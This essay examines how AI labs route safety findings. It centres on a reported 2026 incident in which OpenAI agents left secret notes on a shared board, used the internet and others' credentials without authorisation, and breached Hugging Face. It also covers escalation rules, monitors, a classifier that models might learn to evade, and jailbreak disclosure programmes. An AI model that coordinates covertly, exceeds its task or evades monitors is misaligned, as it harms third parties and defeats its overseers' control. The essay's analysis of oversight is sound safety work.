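The July response began after the agents used the repository so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The responders who investigated the next day took it offline, kept a copy of its contents, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the repository. The rebuild wiped the message board, though that was not its purpose. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

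By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet and started a new board. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later worked out that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of the agents had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

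Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found out through an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its own systems. Investigators following up the alert found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

The owners of the training runs needed the finding from May as much as the security team did. Security staff could close the repository to notes, but the agents in July came from a model that had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI's later analysis found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more frequent during one of the training runs that produced this model. Rebuilding the repository did not remove a habit the model had already learned. Similarly, the owners of Anthropic's training environments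 needed to hear about the notes to "the reviewer".

OpenAI has not explained why the finding did not reach people who could act on it. It does not name the team that saw the board in May or say whom the team told. When WIRED asked why the staff who knew had not alerted the leaders, a spokesperson repeated that, with the benefit of hindsight, the company could have responded earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The outside investigation cannot provide the explanation, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July.

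In August, OpenAI said that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its detection and response before the attack. Since then, it has mostly described public disclosure and better monitors, neither of which would explain what happened to the finding in May.

### How clear the signals were at the time

OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, defended the July response in a post that WIRED quotes. He wrote that his team had not known about the agents' secret messages and that its theory that day was "wildly different from what we know now". He added that there is always room for improvement.

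The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic version of this argument in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American officials had plenty of evidence that Japan might attack, but it was mixed in with many reports that pointed to other targets or to nothing. After the attack, everyone could see which reports had mattered. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect in experiments published in 1975. He asked people to read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and judge how likely each of several outcomes had been. People who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

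Allowing for this means leaving out everything OpenAI learned later. Its investigators eventually traced the first note to 12 May and found that agents had already been using other people's Hugging Face credentials that month. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone knew either fact at the time.

On 26 May, the team could see that agents were using the internet without permission, even though nobody could have been expected to predict an attack on Hugging Face. Other findings that week could have drawn attention away. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists incidents that OpenAI discovered on 25 May, including one in which a model used an exposed access key without authorisation and one in which another model uploaded a file to the internet without telling the user. These incidents might have made the message board seem like one more oddity, or they might equally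 have suggested a pattern, since in each case a model had gone beyond its task.

Telling the security team would have cost perhaps $100 of staff time, so even a 1% chance of averting $100,000 of harm would have justified it. Stopping a training run is much more expensive, so evidence that justifies telling the team may not justify stopping the run.

The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue is easier to defend. Agents in the evaluation, ExploitGym, are supposed to attack software, so a responder would expect alerts about behaviour that looks like an attack, and most such alerts may have been harmless. But the agents were also supposed to work alone. If they were sharing discoveries, the scores no longer measured what one agent could do, so even a responder who saw no danger had a reason to tell the people running the test.

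The responders might also have decided differently if they had known about May, though OpenAI has not said whether they knew. As an invented example, suppose they put the chance of a lasting containment problem at 5%, then learned that another team had seen the same board and actual internet access a month earlier. If that finding is six times as likely when the problem is lasting as when it is not, the chance rises to 24%, which illustrates how much a decision can depend on a finding held by another team.

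By 5 July, the leaders had a compromised repository and a list of weaknesses to fix. Rebuilding and restarting was a reasonable plan given what they knew, but they didn't know about the message board. If they had, they would have known that agents in separate tests were sharing what they learned, and that if one route was closed, the whole group would look for another. That would have been a good reason to delay the restart, or at least to watch for a new board.

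Stuckey's defence therefore works for the leaders' judgement, since hindsight can explain why people misread the evidence in front of them. It fails for the company's because hindsight does not explain why the leaders lacked evidence that their own on-call staff had found eight days before. Wohlstetter's book is also less forgiving than people who cite it tend to suggest, because she describes how the services and departments in Washington and Hawaii each held some of the signals and nobody held them all.

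An earlier failure was different because the warning reached people with authority and they rejected it, so better routing would not have helped. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees had e-mailed top executives months before, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitors for misbehaving models were not running in the July evaluations.

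It is harder to judge how much an earlier response would have achieved. The Next Web reported in its headline that OpenAI said the signals could have prevented the breach, but the company said only that they "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisers IANS, treats the case as one of missed warnings despite visible evidence. Neither source shows how unusual the June alert looked. If on-call staff had correctly let 200 similar evaluations continue that month, their advice was ordinary practice. OpenAI could test this by giving experienced responders from elsewhere a batch of June alerts that includes this one, with the outcomes removed, and asking which they would have passed on.

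### The memos before Three Mile Island

An engineer had warned in writing of the danger before the Three Mile Island accident, so it is hard to argue that the danger was clear only in hindsight. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant and let cooling water escape. An instrument reading led the operators to think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and no serious damage followed.

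Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. One of its engineers, Joseph Kelly, looked into the Davis-Besse event and wrote to seven colleagues on 1 November 1977, suggesting that the company give operators clearer guidance on when they could turn off the emergency water. He got one reply, from an engineer in the department that dealt with customers, who thought the operators had acted correctly given their training.

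Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, warned on 9 February 1978 that the same event at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. A week later, after talking to colleagues, he sent a revised procedure for operators. John Kemeny's presidential commission later noted that Dunn had written his warning 13 months before the accident and that it had led to no new instructions.

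The memo stalled because the customer department worried that leaving the pumps on could fill the whole cooling system with water and strain it. On 3 August 1978, nearly six months after Dunn's warning, the department's manager, Donald Hallman, asked Bruce Karrasch, who ran another engineering department, to resolve the concern. Hallman still had no written answer when the accident happened.

Dunn had done most of what could be expected of an author. He stated the danger, estimated how likely it was, proposed a remedy and sent it to a named manager. Hallman's doubt was also sensible. But the department that could write to the plants was waiting for an answer from a department that treated the question as routine, and nobody had a deadline for deciding whether to give operators the new instructions in the meantime. If Dunn had kept responsibility for the decision until the plants received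 the procedure, he would at least have known that it had not gone out.

Investigators find memos like these after an accident because they know what to look for. Babcock & Wilcox's engineers must have written many other warnings about problems that never occurred, and a company that acted on all of them immediately would have overwhelmed its customers with instructions. The company lacked a quick way to find out whether Dunn was right. Karrasch's department had more than seven months to do this, and only needed to compare two risks.

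### Five routes compared

The management scholar Jay Galbraith explained in the 1970s why such questions get stuck between departments. In his account, an organisation handles routine work with rules and sends exceptions up to a manager the affected departments share. More uncertain work produces more exceptions, until the managers at the top cannot keep up. The organisation can then reduce the need to exchange information, for example by allowing more time or giving a unit everything it needs to work alone. Or it can increase its capacity to handle information, through better information systems or through lateral links, which let the people who know the details settle matters directly with other departments.

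Galbraith listed these links roughly in order of the resources they take, starting with direct contact between two managers, then liaison staff, temporary task forces, permanent teams and managers whose whole job is to integrate departments. Direct contact takes the fewest resources, but it depends on people knowing whom to call. A lab with 12 teams has 66 possible pairs of teams, and a new employee will know few of them.

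The table compares five routes that a lab might use. It shows how many working days per week each route would take at an invented lab with 2,000 employees and 12 deployment teams.

| Route | Cost | Strongest for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each kind of finding | Part of each owner's job | Familiar problems | New behaviour is on nobody's list |
| A liaison in every deployment team, one day a week | 12 days | Findings that need local knowledge | The liaison may take the host team's side |
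| A daily one-hour meeting of eight people from different teams | 5 days | Findings that cross categories | Sixty findings a week get five minutes each |
| Twenty messages a week to everybody, one minute each | About 83 days | Rare warnings that affect everyone | Each reader expects somebody else to act |
| A searchable archive | Upkeep | Linking a new event to an old one | Nobody searches it |

A lab can start by naming an owner for each known kind of behaviour, and one more for new behaviour that fits nowhere else. This last owner would not have to solve each problem, only find someone who can and stay responsible until they accept it. OpenAI's new disclosure process has some of these features. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says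 Report*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further. The process sorts cases by how much investigation they need before publication, so nobody has to decide first whether something is a security problem or a training problem.

Before announcing this process, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the process would cover incidents in training, evaluation and deployment. All three matter for routing, because the message board began in training and caused damage in an evaluation. But OpenAI built the process to inform the public, and simpler cases have deadlines of six or 12 working days. Live alerts need a different route, and the company is adding an escalation protocol for them.

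Liaison staff can supply the missing context. A security specialist who spent a day a week with the team that saw the board in May would probably have heard about it and understood why it mattered. But a liaison who works among colleagues with a launch date may become loyal to them and start to see their problems as they do, so the safety team should decide the liaison's pay and promotion.

A joint meeting is better for findings like the one in June, which concerned security, training and the validity of a test. Representatives of all three could have compared what they knew. How often the meeting happens matters a great deal, because a finding waits three and a half days on average for a weekly meeting, and the Hugging Face attack began four days after the evaluations resumed. Meetings can also produce a stalemate like the one at Babcock & Wilcox unless someone is assigned to answer the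 open question by a fixed date.

Telling everybody takes up many people's time, and even a small broadcast can get little response. Kelly's memo to seven people got one reply. Broadcasting makes sense for a warning that changes what most readers should do, such as "agents may be leaving one another notes in shared systems, so check yours". The author of a request that one person must act on should name that person.

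An archive would have been most useful on 5 July. If the on-call staff had written a short record on 27 June that named the repository, responders searching for that name eight days later would have found the message board. An incident system could run this search automatically whenever someone opens a new case, so nobody would have to remember to do it. The search can still miss records that use different words for the same thing. For example, a search for "covert communication" will not find a record about "agent notes" unless the system looks for similar meanings.

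OpenAI also said, in an account of its monitoring published on 29 October, that its most urgent alerts go to both security and training staff. In September, monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, it found that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

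The replay is weaker evidence about routing than about detection, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. An alert sounded on 27 June, and people read it and traced it to the right evaluation, but the replay cannot reproduce the decision that followed. The September case is more persuasive because OpenAI paused training after a person had seen the alert, although by then everyone at the company knew what such an alert could lead to.

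Nobody seems to have compared these five routes on real safety findings, and Galbraith was writing about ordinary business decisions. But the routes fail in different ways, so a lab can combine those that take little staff time. At the invented lab, an owner for unclassified findings, a short daily meeting and an automatic search would together take perhaps ten person-days a week, less than the liaisons alone.

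### When secrecy decides who may read

Restricting access to a finding filters its readers by their permissions rather than by what they know. Wohlstetter describes an extreme example from 1941, when American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. Officials guarded this secret so closely that only a small group in Washington, and not the commanders in Hawaii, saw the messages regularly.

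The harm from restricting access to a finding depends on how many employees would recognise the problem. Suppose a lab opens a file to a random tenth of its staff. If 20 employees would understand the finding, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them can read it. If only three would, the chance is 27%. Restrictions therefore do the most harm when understanding a finding takes rare knowledge, as is the case for many of the biological and security findings that labs restrict most.

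Labs have good reasons to keep some biological and security findings secret. A transcript in which a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon is itself dangerous, and a description of an unrepaired security flaw can help an attacker. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) relays a Reuters investigation in which five people described warnings to OpenAI's executives and board that too many employees could read internal documents. Much of the company's code sat in one shared store, where staff could look up technical details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI replies that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems.

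The concern became more pressing in October, after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Court documents allege that he also used an internal AI tool to search for information about executives' travel. A good search tool would have helped OpenAI's responders on 5 July, but it would also help a spy find information.

Splitting a finding in two often eases the conflict between sharing it and protecting sensitive details. American intelligence agencies put a "tear line" in some reports, with the sensitive details above it and a version for more readers below. A lab could do this with many safety findings, because other teams rarely need the dangerous details. For example, "The biological-weapons filter has been off on the contractor platforms since May" doesn't explain how to make a weapon, but anyone running a similar platform at Anthropic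 would have known from it what to check. The author still has to judge what can safely go below the line. If a new attack works on every model, even a short description may reveal too much.

Lawyers can also restrict access to findings to preserve attorney–client privilege. In the United States, this privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice from opponents in court, but it does not protect the underlying facts. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on the causes of a data breach. The bank had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant, which made it look more like a business document than legal advice. A cautious lawyer may conclude from such a case that fewer engineers should see future reports.

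OpenAI worked with outside counsel on the Hugging Face incident, and some of its technical experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, assisted those lawyers. This is common after a serious breach, and OpenAI still published 37 pages of findings. WIRED reports that attorneys general from 15 states had asked the company to preserve evidence and that Alabama's had sent it a subpoena. Under this kind of legal scrutiny, staff may hesitate to write frankly about who ignored what. A lab can reduce this problem by recording facts and repairs in ordinary engineering documents for the teams that need them, and discussing legal liability in separate ones.

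### Reports from outside researchers

Outsiders have even less idea whom to tell. In October 2025, the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak, a technique that got a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI) to answer many kinds of harmful request. He sent a report to the company's safety address with screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

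Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed other companies and found few better routes. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across many disciplines. It points users to the feedback options in its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they received no acknowledgement and found no way to track a report or describe the method behind a harmful answer. Here again, outsiders can report software flaws to the security team but cannot reach the separate team needed to deal with flaws in a model's behaviour.

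OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for reporting jailbreaks that concern biological, chemical and similar weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit their findings for grading against criteria they cannot see. The agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher whose technique works on several companies' models may report it to more than one of them. A finding can therefore reach the right team at one lab while other labs remain exposed to the same technique.

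Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings. Even then, labs disputed how serious the findings were and didn't guarantee that they would act on them. Similarly, security researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports of flaws that exposed employees' internal communications.

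These accounts come mostly from people whose reports were poorly received, and Gleave's organisation does the kind of work he wants labs to take more seriously. The complaints also tend to overlook how much work it takes labs to check reports. If an open form brings in 1,000 reports a week, five of them serious, and each report takes ten minutes to check, finding those five takes about 167 hours a week, or four full-time jobs.

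Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some labs also have a legal motive for not responding to reports. If a company records a danger and then fails to fix it, the record may help someone sue for negligence. They offer no direct evidence that any lab ignores reports for this reason, and outsiders would see the same silence if the mailbox were understaffed. The remedies differ, because more staff would not help a company that prefers not to know about dangers.

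Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open than its biological programme. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber abilities. The greater danger of publishing biological details could also explain part of it.

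One proposal is an independent clearing house that would take reports all year, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected lab at once, then keep the reports secret for a limited time while the labs make repairs. Software security has had something like this since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began passing reports of flaws to the companies concerned. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. With it, researchers don't have to find the right company contact, and it could remove duplicates before anyone at a lab reads them. But the labs can choose whether to take part, and each would still need a person whose job is to accept the report and find the team that can fix the model.

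## Escalation, the power to stop, and channels around the filter

The person who accepts a report also needs to know how soon to act and whether they are allowed to stop the system. Bert Dunn's warning about cooling water reached a manager at Babcock & Wilcox, who asked another department a sensible question and waited months for an answer. An escalation rule sets in advance who decides, how long they have, and what happens if they don't answer.

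### The parts of an escalation rule

A complete rule has four parts. Staff first give the finding a severity level, which is a judgement of how bad it could be. The level sets a deadline and identifies the decider, one named person with the authority to act. The last part is the default action, which is what happens to the system if nobody decides in time. An invented lab might use these levels:

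| Level | Example | Deadline | Decider | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model has reached a system outside its test | 30 minutes | On-call responder | The run stops |
| 2 | Agents are exchanging messages without permission | 4 hours | Head of evaluations | No new runs start |
| 3 | A training task rewards cheating | 2 working days | Owner of the environment | The task leaves the training mix |
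| 4 | A model's tone seems odd | 1 week | Owner of unclassified findings | The finding moves up a level |

Nobody knows at first how serious a new finding is. A cautious lab would choose the level that fits the worst plausible explanation and lower it as staff rule out explanations. Responders could then put the agents' notes at level 2 without having to predict an attack.

The deadline has to match how fast the harm can happen. Suppose a model that escapes its sandbox takes six hours to reach customers' data. If a monitor runs every hour, staff hear of an alert within 30 minutes, and the person deciding takes up to two hours, the lab will act within three and a half hours. But if the monitor runs once a night, even an instant decision will come too late three times out of four.

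Many organisations don't specify a default action, so the system usually keeps running when nobody responds. A deadline alone doesn't prevent this. If Hallman had given Karrasch a week to reply and heard nothing, the plants would still have had their old instructions.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI adopted a protocol with most of these parts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

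The new rule changes what responders have to prove. In June, on-call staff traced an alert to an evaluation that was supposed to involve hacking and advised that the evaluation could continue. They apparently needed a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need proof that the alert was false to let it continue, and they could not have found any because the alert was true. But the rule would have helped only if the alert, which came from a tool that had noticed unusual network activity, had counted as severe enough for a page.

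According to OpenAI's report, teams are responsible for pausing work when issues are unresolved, although CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that the pause would be automatic. In August, OpenAI was still building software to end an evaluation when nobody answers an alert. Until that software works, the model will keep running if responders miss an alert, however strict the rule for pausing is.

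OpenAI was also still writing its severity levels. Its planned triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, so they would cover the notes staff saw in May and June. For training runs, it plans separate thresholds for when to contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next run. It has promised to decide who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.

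Labs need someone to decide when to restart work as well as when to pause it. In July, OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations two days after finding its repository compromised, although the leaders of its incident response did not know what other staff had seen on the agents' message board. A rule could require whoever approves a restart to first see every earlier finding about the same system.

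OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But it expanded and revised the monitors after the attack, so knowledge of the attack may have shaped them. Agents had reached the internet about 76 hours before they first got Hugging Face's systems to disclose secrets. OpenAI later said the page would have come at least 30 hours ahead. At 30 hours, the agents would already have had internet access for nearly two days, but there would still have been plenty of time for a pause if the responders had ordered one.

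### When the software acts first

Anthropic's classifier for its test environments blocks the action and ends the task before it alerts a person. According to Anthropic, the block comes before the software carries out the model's request, so the model does no damage in the time it takes someone to read the transcript. The classifier looks for aggressive probing of a test environment, attempts to escape it, and unexpected internet access.

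Letting the software act first makes sense when it can stop something small, such as one attempt at one test. An evaluation may consist of thousands of attempts, and staff can repeat the lost one. But ending one task may achieve little. In July, if a classifier had stopped one agent on the message board, the others could have continued. The person who gets the alert therefore still needs a rule for deciding whether to stop the whole evaluation.

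When automatic blocking is used in training, a model that loses its reward whenever the classifier intervenes will learn to avoid triggering the classifier, either by behaving better or by hiding what it does. Anthropic modified the version used in training to avoid encouraging evasion, but does not explain how.

The company used a stricter default for whole training environments. It paused the higher-risk ones for several weeks while it built the classifier. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still off until staff could review them by hand, and others until a better version of the classifier was ready. Under this default, slow reviews delayed training but did not expose anybody to an unchecked environment.

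Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to give their monitors the limits of each exercise. If a model exceeds those limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

### What false pauses cost

Suppose a training run uses $1 million of computing a day. A two-hour pause then costs about $83,000. If pausing during a real incident averts $10 million of harm, pausing is worthwhile under the p × B rule whenever the alert has more than about a 0.8% chance of being real. Pausing by default can therefore be worthwhile even if 99 of every 100 severe alerts are false. If ending a single $50 task averted the same harm, it would be worthwhile at any chance above 1 in 200,000.

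Staff may find such a rule hard to accept even when its benefits outweigh the lost time. With ten severe alerts a week and a 1% chance that each is real, the lab loses 20 hours a week to pauses, or 12% of the run, and sees a real incident about once every ten weeks. An engineer who joined two months ago may have seen 80 pauses, all for false alarms, and her manager will want fewer of them.

The easiest way to reduce the number of pauses is to dismiss more alerts as false. OpenAI's rule gives responders 30 minutes to clear a flag, and clearing it spares them an argument with the owner of an expensive run. If pauses become frequent, responders may start clearing flags that are probably false rather than conclusively false. Anthropic's human reviewers dismissed some correct flags even though upholding one meant only that an environment needed repair. A lab could watch for this by recording the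 reason for each dismissal and having someone from another team recheck a random sample.

Engineers can also build the weakness into the system. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They had programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The car recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and spent one of those seconds waiting. The delay was only part of the failure, because the car had detected Herzberg more than four seconds earlier but kept changing how it classified her.

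The engineers had a real problem, since a car that brakes hard for shadows can itself cause a crash. Stopping an AI model can cause harm too. Switching off a model may interrupt customers' important work, whereas a paused training run can continue from a saved copy. A reasonable default would be to pause internal experiments but take a milder step with live products, such as removing one feature or returning to the previous version. These milder steps have to be ready in advance. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, restoring the previous version took about 24 hours.

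Long pauses also delay product work. From April 2026, Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and written criteria make it harder to end a pause just because people are tired of it. Most teams had returned by early summer.

### Toyota's line-stop cord

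Car factories have decades of experience with letting any worker trigger a stop. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord above the line, without needing permission. A light and a tune alert the team leader, but the line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point at the end of the workstation. The line then stops automatically unless the leader has solved the problem and pulled the cord again.

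Two published counts differ widely, but both show that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord routinely. BBC News reported in 2007 that they pulled it 2,000 times a week, compared with twice a week at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, and attributed Ford's low number to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. A 1992 Harvard Business School case by Kazuhiro Mishina gives nearly a dozen pulls per worker per shift at Georgetown, of which typically one stopped the line. With hundreds of workers, that would come to thousands of pulls a day. The BBC's source may have counted something narrower, or practice may have changed.

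Mishina's figures help explain why so many pulls were tolerable. If a leader solves 11 problems out of 12 before the car reaches the fixed point, most pulls take only a minute of the leader's time. Toyota also divides the line into segments with a few cars between them, so one segment can stop for several minutes before the next runs out of work. An AI lab could copy both features by letting a responder freeze one group of agents while the rest continue. In August, OpenAI was developing a similar tool to halt evaluations by task, type of agent or type of workload.

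Ford's workers may have seen more than two problems a week, even though they pulled the cord only twice. Similarly, a lab whose staff never stop a run should find out whether they believe they are allowed to. Counting pauses separately from proven incidents would help, because a manager judged on the number of pauses will discourage staff from pausing.

The comparison has limits. A team leader can often see within a minute that a bolt is missing, but a responder may need an hour to understand what an agent was doing. The cord also catches mistakes in assembly better than mistakes in design. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats that could trap the accelerator and pedals that could stick, and a worker who fitted those parts correctly had no reason to pull the cord. A difference between two plants also doesn't prove that the cord made Toyota's cars better, since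 Toyota trained its workers and leaders differently too.

### Who can stop a launch

In their launch reviews, the three companies below all separate the staff who assess a model's dangers from the people who decide whether to launch it. The entries come from OpenAI's 2025 framework and its account of the July incident, Anthropic's 2026 policy, and Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*.

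| Company | Who assesses or recommends | Who decides | Who oversees the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone they appoint | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Staff who prepare the risk assessment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the Risk Report |
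| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate body such as its AGI Safety Council | The AGI Safety Council reviews how staff apply the framework |

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one is useful because a model without an adequate case does not launch, even if reviewers haven't proved that it is dangerous.

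OpenAI's chief executive can accept a risk against the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse that decision, and OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board and its committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. But directors can use these powers only if they learn of the disagreement in time. A rule delaying any launch against the group's advice until two days after the directors hear about it would give them time to act.

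Microsoft's early tests of GPT-4 show that a company can bypass a safety review. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested the unreleased model in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but after the article appeared, the company acknowledged that small tests had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed them first.

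OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by chance rather than through the review process. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, an employee asked a director about it as she left a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The tests may have done little harm, but a board that relies on chance conversations to learn of skipped safety reviews will probably miss some. A technical lock would be more dependable. The software that serves a model to users could block any unreleased version that lacks a recorded approval.

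Launch reviews also come too late to catch some dangers. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to some large internal deployments. METR's template is stricter for models that can complete machine-learning projects that would take an expert a day. Before staff use such a model internally, a governance board and an outside organisation should both approve the case that it will not sabotage the company or dangerously accelerate AI research.

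### Warnings that go past the manager

Employees sometimes warn a company's leaders directly because the normal route has failed or seems too slow. Five days before one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, e-mailed the unit's head, other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news site, reported this that December. Miller wrote that the test cars were routinely in accidents, that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, and that some operators seemed poorly trained. He wanted Uber to run fewer cars and put two people in each.

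The car had one operator on the night of the crash, and she had been watching a video on her phone. Uber had cut the crew from two to one some months earlier, and it put two people in the front seats again when it resumed testing on public roads at the end of the year.

Miller's warning reached people with the authority to act on it, as a routing system is supposed to ensure, but his e-mail set no deadline for a reply and no default action if none came. He sent it on a Tuesday. If a rule had required an answer within two working days and fewer cars on the road until one came, the reduction would have started on Thursday, three days before the crash on Sunday night. Nobody can be sure that this car would have been among those taken off the road. It is hard to fault executives for not retraining their drivers in five days, but ordering cars to stay in the garage takes only minutes.

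A California law, SB 53, now requires the largest AI developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company and to update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action taken. The requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must also share the reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, though they need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses.

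The monthly update would have been an improvement for Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn, whose memos at Babcock & Wilcox sat in other people's in-trays. An employee who reports a concern learns from the update that the company has at least opened the case. An empty update is a reason to take the concern elsewhere, and the law also protects the employee if they take it to the state's attorney general or a federal authority.

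However, SB 53 sets no deadline for a company to finish investigating and requires no precautions in the meantime. With a warning like Miller's, the first required update would still have been weeks away when the crash happened. The law also limits protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who has seen agents leaving each other notes might reasonably conclude that the channel isn't meant for her.

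Companies can offer more than the law requires. A lab could accept any safety concern from anyone who works there, including contractors, and answer within the deadlines in its escalation rule. It would then receive more weak reports, and the person reading them would need time to do so.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Staff can also talk to outsiders, if the company lets them in. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a lab and see much of what its employees see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the old practice of testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The dates support this conclusion, though Apollo has an interest in it because it tests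 models for deception and hopes to do embedded evaluation itself.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

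Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the highest of its three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, while a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab with which they have other significant business.

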